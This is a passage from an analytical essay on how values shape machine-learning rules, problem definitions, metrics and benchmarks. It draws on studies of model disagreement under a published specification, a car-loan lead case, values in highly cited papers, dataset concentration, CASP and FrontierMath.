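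In one request, a user with a board meeting in half an hour asks for a paragraph claiming, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's computing costs. The model must choose between doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice. The team also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one side, which made it harder to refuse or correct them. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

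Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). In a varied subset of about 300,000 scenarios, at least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000.

Models from different companies might disagree only because their rules differ, so the team also examined five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow OpenAI's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the specification and judged whether each answer complied. A majority of these judges found all five answers non-compliant in 0.7% of scenarios where the five models largely agreed, and in 9.7% of scenarios where the models disagreed strongly.

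Zhang and colleagues argue that if five very different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. In some cases they found that the rules conflicted directly. When a request for information might be dangerous or might serve legitimate research, answering risks breaking the safety rules and refusing breaks the instruction to "assume best intentions". Their argument is plausible for the examples they examined, but difficult requests could also divide the models and lead all five to answer badly when the rules are clear. Even among the most divisive scenarios, the judges accepted at least one answer in about 90% of cases.

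The rules can also be too loose to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the judges found every answer compliant.

The judges often disagreed with each other. Claude flagged 48.1% of answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, while o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, all five models failed in 49.4% of the most divisive scenarios instead of 9.7%.

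Most of the disagreements the researchers checked came from different readings of the rules. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for university. A model supplied an outline without either topic. o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The specification requires factual accuracy but doesn't settle whether an omission can violate that requirement.

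The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so the rates are weak evidence of how often rules conflict in ordinary use. Several of the researchers had ties to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. They chose OpenAI's specification because it was the only detailed one publicly available at the time, and they could find its faults because OpenAI had published it.

A good argument for writing rules down is that people can then inspect and challenge them. Mahmoud and colleagues could work out how much of a rubric's weight rewarded inclusion because they could read and count its criteria. A reward model trained on votes may also reward inclusion, but it has no written criterion that anyone can point to. Poorer students could object to a written rule against mentioning Pell Grants, but with the chatbot they would first have to discover the omission. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic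 Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the people a system affects need ways to contest and change its objectives. Publishing the rules makes them easier to contest but doesn't give anyone the power to change them.

The argument against relying on written rules is that they leave the hard cases to whoever applies them. A company could rule on the home-school curriculum and add that case to the specification as an example, which would help with similar requests. But 3,307 values form almost 5.5 million pairs, so no company can settle every conflict in advance. If a model does the grading during training, its interpretation of the rules determines how the remaining cases are graded, and the public can't learn that interpretation from the published text.

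## Studies of how researchers choose problems and metrics

A finished metric rarely shows which alternatives its makers considered or why they rejected them. Finding out requires watching people choose metrics, or reading enough of their work to see what they usually prefer.

### From "quality" to a credit score

Passi and Barocas followed one such choice at an American company they call DataVector. One of them worked there as a data scientist between June and November 2017, and the research produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. The project they describe was for CarCorp, a subsidiary that collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history, and sells these leads to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

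The staff first had to decide what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and chose to define quality by whether the dealer could arrange a loan for that person. Dealers have different rules for approving loans, so the task became matching each person with the dealers most likely to approve one.

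That required records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but dealers had little reason to tell it which ones they had approved, and few did. The data scientists advised the company to start collecting this information. In the meantime, the staff looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

They chose credit scores, because people with higher scores are more likely to get a loan. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, so the task became predicting the rest. The law prevented it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, so it had to use ranges from other firms, and the ranges overlapped. One firm might use 476–525 where another used 451–500.

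The business analysts then simplified the problem. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan, so the model only had to sort people into two classes, above 500 and below. Most of the overlaps no longer mattered, but the 476–525 range included people on both sides of the line, and many records fell into it. At best, the models were slightly better than chance at separating them. Free tax data for each postal area didn't help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but decided against it because they couldn't tell whether the data would be useful without buying them first. Two months later the company halted the project.

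At each step, the staff replaced something they couldn't measure with something they could. Each replacement was reasonable, and the staff still described the goal as improving the quality of leads. But a business analyst had come to see the problem in terms of its last definition, and he later attributed the project's failure to the difficulty of telling one bad credit score from another.

The definitions would have treated borrowers differently. Matching gives most people a chance with some dealer, but a model trained on dealers' past decisions will repeat any prejudice in them. The 500 threshold might introduce dealers to people they would normally have overlooked, but somebody with a score of 490 might never reach a dealer, even one who had lent to similar people before. Passi and Barocas don't think either definition is clearly fairer. The staff never discussed the choice in ethical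 terms, and it depended on the available data, the cost of more data and the limits of the models. None of the definitions measured whether a loan would be good for the borrower.

The case is a single abandoned project, which Passi and Barocas chose because it showed the work of defining the problem especially clearly. They saw similar patterns in the company's other projects. The case shows how people can make a value-laden choice without noticing, but not how often convenience determines the choice.

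*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests testing whether a proposed target predicts related outcomes, a simple check that might have helped CarCorp. The company could have used the few dealer decisions it had to see how often people on each side of 500 got loans. According to the paper, researchers still need to develop standard procedures for such checks.

### What influential papers present as good

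In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper line by line and noted every property that a sentence presented as desirable. If a sentence reported that a new method beat the previous best, for example, they recorded performance as a value.

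They started their list of values with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, so that they wouldn't overlook these. They then coded ten papers, discussing each sentence until everyone agreed, and added new values to the list as they found them. They coded the remaining papers in the same way, extending the list only when the whole team agreed. They ended up with more than 3,500 coded sentences and 59 values.

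Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

The team also rated how each paper justified its project. Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no societal need, 17 named one without explaining the project's connection to it, and 15 explained the connection at least partly, 4 of them rigorously. One paper discussed possible harm and another mentioned it briefly. The other 98 didn't mention it, including papers on identifying people in images and swapping faces.

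How the papers define these values matters as much as how often they mention them. Birhane and colleagues found that the papers consistently defined performance as accuracy averaged over all test examples, weighted equally. Suppose a test contains 900 photographs from rich countries and 100 from poor ones. A model that classifies 95% of the first group and 60% of the second correctly scores 91.5%, while one that classifies 90% of each correctly scores 90%. If the researchers averaged the two groups' results instead, the second model would score higher, at 90% to 77.5%. None of the papers discussed such alternatives. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources. More often, efficiency meant being able to train a larger model or use more data.

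Two people independently coded 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time about the values in a sentence, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because most values are absent from most sentences. Two people who each marked a random 5% of sentences would agree on about 90% of them. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, the coders scored 0.45 for the values in each paper, 0.60 for societal justification and 0.79 for discussion of harm. The exact percentages for individual values are uncertain, but careless coding can't explain a gap as wide as the one between performance and justice.

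The team chose highly cited papers for their influence, and such papers aren't typical. The papers also show what their authors expected reviewers to reward, which may differ from what the authors care about. Leaving out any discussion of society isn't always a fault. A proof that an algorithm reaches the right answer may have hundreds of uses, and its author may have nothing useful to add about any of them.

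Birhane and colleagues also argue that these values, as the papers define them, concentrate power in large companies and elite universities. Counting sentences can't establish this, but they do show that the share of papers in their sample with corporate authors rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. They also cite a separate automated study that found a smaller rise among all papers at the same conferences, from 10% in 2005 to 30% at ICML and 35% at NeurIPS in 2019. Companies may have spread these values or hired researchers who already held them.

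The sample ends just before NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement of their work's broader impact in 2020, so the 1% figure may not hold for later papers. Because the team published its coding scheme and every annotation, other researchers could recode the same sentences, or apply the scheme to newer papers to see whether the statements changed anything.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

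Most researchers don't define performance themselves, because they use a dataset that others already use. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how concentrated dataset use was across 133 research tasks between 2015 and 2020, using data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to datasets.

Koch and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient for each task, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median was 0.60. A task with ten datasets would have this value if researchers used one 64 times and each of the others 4 times. After adjusting for the size and age of the tasks, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140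 recorded uses across the whole catalogue.

In more than half of the tasks, researchers used datasets borrowed from other tasks at least 57.8% of the time. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used a dataset designed for that purpose. An extreme case of reuse is a set of medical records from the Pima, a Native American people with high rates of diabetes. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that machine-learning researchers have used the records thousands of times as a practice problem, and that the Pima saw no significant fall in diabetes or obesity from taking part in the original research.

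The concentration also affects who pays for the tests. Koch and colleagues list eight leading face recognition datasets. Four received funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and the creators of two have since withdrawn them.

Tasks involving language are an exception. In half of them, researchers borrowed datasets less than 27.4% of the time, and concentration rose more slowly than elsewhere, if it rose at all. Koch and colleagues suggest that text may be easier to collect and label, or that larger research communities are better at producing their own datasets. Heavy concentration therefore isn't inevitable. Some concentration is also useful, since people find a dataset's faults by using it a lot, and only a few institutions hold data such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. The study can't show how much concentration is too much, and it ends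 before general-purpose language models changed how the field tests its systems.

### The case for a common task

The statistician David Donoho makes a strong case for shared metrics in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). He credits much of machine learning's success to the "common task framework", in which competitors train on a public dataset and a referee scores their entries on data they haven't seen. Koch and colleagues trace the practice to government funders who were disappointed by AI research in the 1980s and wanted a better idea of what their grants were buying.

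The main advantage of a common task is that it guards against self-deception, because everyone uses the same data and metric and somebody else does the scoring. A researcher who designs both a method and its test can easily pick a test that suits the method without meaning to cheat. If a new method is no better than the old one, it has an even chance of winning any fair comparison. But a researcher who can choose among five independent comparisons has a 97% chance of finding at least one that favours the new method.

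A shared benchmark also lets researchers compare and check claims quickly and at low cost. Koch and colleagues note that a wealthy institution can pay for the data once, and poorer groups can then use them. Researchers can see whether a method is an improvement without waiting for peer review or agreeing on a theory. Moritz Hardt, who has catalogued the criticisms of benchmarks, adds that a benchmark's most dependable result is its ranking of models, not their scores. On the new ImageNet test set, the models' scores fell but their order stayed the same, which supports his view. A ranking is enough for someone who only has to decide which method to develop further.

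AlphaFold is probably the strongest example in favour of the approach. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict the shapes of proteins. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can train on the answers. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so well that the organisers recognised it as a solution to the problem for single proteins. Biologists could believe the result at once because DeepMind had chosen neither the proteins nor the metric. The metric was also close to what biologists wanted, since it measures how near the predicted positions in a protein are to the real ones.

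The CASP contest's clearest contribution was to show everyone that AlphaFold's method worked. The contest may not have caused the breakthrough, since it had already run for more than two decades and AlphaFold also depended on new learning methods, a public archive of known protein shapes and a lot of computing power.

### Who defines progress

Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli argue in *Value-Laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020) that a successful method changes the tests researchers use to judge its rivals. Deep learning does best with large datasets and powerful computers. As it became popular, researchers tested methods more often under those conditions, which made deep learning look better still. A hospital worried about privacy might prefer a slightly less accurate method that needs a thousandth of the data, but a leaderboard that records only accuracy would rank that method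 lower. Dotan later joined Birhane's team, so the two critiques aren't fully independent.

Their argument explains how a field can come to define progress by what its favourite method does well, but it doesn't show that the progress is imaginary. CASP's organisers were scoring predictions long before deep learning became popular, and AlphaFold won by their criteria.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) focuses on who has the power to decide which benchmarks researchers use. Anybody can publish a benchmark, but it has little influence unless other people adopt it, and they are more likely to adopt one from a famous laboratory. Researchers with less money can either compete on the established benchmarks or build alternatives, which they have to justify by the standards of the established ones. For example, most popular benchmarks for language models test only English, and those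 that cover less widely used languages are often translations of English tests. Few people may notice even an excellent Swahili test written from local sources.

Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young to call this a structural injustice. Nobody designed the system, and most of the individual decisions behind it are defensible. They consider it avoidable, because the large laboratories could change the system and choose not to. Koch and colleagues' figures support the claim that a few institutions supply the popular datasets. Neither work measures how much valuable research the system has displaced, which would be very hard.

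Branford and Kraft's most troubling example is FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for it, but OpenAI and Epoch AI kept their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it promoted partly on its FrontierMath score. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The secrecy was a good reason to distrust the score until someone tested o3 on problems that OpenAI had never seen, but it doesn't show that the score was false, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

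Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, objects that a better score often does not explain why a method works. He wants researchers to state an idea, work out what pattern it predicts in a real model, and design an experiment to look for it. One of his examples is mixup, which trains a model on blends of two examples and their labels. The idea is that this makes the model behave smoothly between examples. If so, its output should change roughly in proportion as one image gradually turns into another, and the model should memorise fewer wrong labels. A small laboratory can test both predictions without achieving a record score.

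Diaz-Rodriguez would keep benchmarks as one tool among several, but asks reviewers not to reject a paper mainly because it lacks a record score. This would help researchers who can't afford huge experiments. But someone still has to decide whether the predicted pattern has appeared, and he accepts rough patterns, such as a quantity that is "usually increasing", with some exceptions. This gives researchers a freedom to interpret their own results that they wouldn't have with a common task. He limits that freedom by asking them to say in advance where the pattern should disappear. An outside referee could limit it further by holding back some models or data for a final test.

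### Are rival metrics enough?

Branford and Kraft accept that science needs some shared standards, and Donoho's framework doesn't require any particular metric, so the two sides agree on more than their language suggests. They differ over what to do about a biased metric.

A defender of the common task can reply that anyone who dislikes a test should publish a better one. This has worked. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used a set of faces they had balanced by sex and skin colour to test commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. An audit a year later found that the companies they had named had greatly reduced the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru had changed what those companies measured, though wide press coverage also made the results hard to ignore.

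Koch and colleagues' data suggest that this is unusual. In more than half of the tasks, at least 62.5% of the datasets in use had been made for that task, yet researchers did most of their testing on datasets borrowed from other tasks. Too few researchers seem willing to adopt new datasets, and funding more datasets won't fix that by itself. Koch and colleagues recommend funding less wealthy institutions to create good datasets. Conferences or regulators might also have to ask for results on those datasets.

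Branford and Kraft would go further and have regulators provide places where the people affected can debate and contest how AI systems are tested. They favour tests for particular places and uses over general ones. But if fifty communities each write their own test, nobody can easily compare the results, and a company can advertise whichever ones make its model look good. Still, the protection against self-deception comes from the hidden data and the independent referee, and neither depends on who wrote the questions. A contest could keep both while letting a much wider group of people decide what to ask.

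### What disclosure can reveal

A milder remedy is to let designers choose their own metrics but make them explain their choices. Nyrup distinguishes explanations of the values that motivated a decision from explanations of its likely effects on things people care about. He considers how well each would reveal the values that enter through problem formulation, the balance of errors and unintended solutions.

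Stating motives works best for problem formulation. If CarCorp had written that it chose a threshold of 500 because dealers wouldn't share their decisions and the credit ranges overlapped, a reader could have seen that it chose the threshold for convenience and asked what would happen to people just below it. Nyrup thinks this can work even if the designers never thought about values, because asking why they preferred one definition to another usually reveals their values. The timing matters because the analyst who later described the project in terms of credit scores might have left out the earlier definitions.

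Designers' motives are less informative about the balance of errors. Designers can say how much weight they gave to misses, false alarms or differences between groups. But the makers of the hospital software could have truthfully said that they wanted to predict costs, and no reader would have suspected a racial bias. Researchers needed evidence about the software's effects, in the form of independent records of illness, to find the bias and then trace it to the choice of cost.

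When a system finds a solution that nobody foresaw, its designers cannot disclose a motive for it, because they did not choose it. Nyrup describes a program for classifying skin lesions that learned that malignant lesions in its training photographs were more likely to have a ruler next to them. An honest account of the designers' aims would have said that they wanted to detect cancer, and would not have revealed what the program had learned.

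Evidence about effects is more useful here, since a test on photographs without rulers would expose the fault. But someone first has to think of rulers or notice that the program is failing. Software that highlights the parts of an image behind a decision might show that the program relies on the ruler, although Nyrup warns that such tools examine only a few of the possible cases and can mislead people about the rest. Departures from the goal that cause no obvious failure are even harder to detect.

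The same limits apply to benchmarks. If OpenAI and Epoch AI had announced their partnership from the start, readers would have known to ask who had seen the FrontierMath problems. They still wouldn't have known how many of the problems contained errors, because Epoch AI didn't know either.
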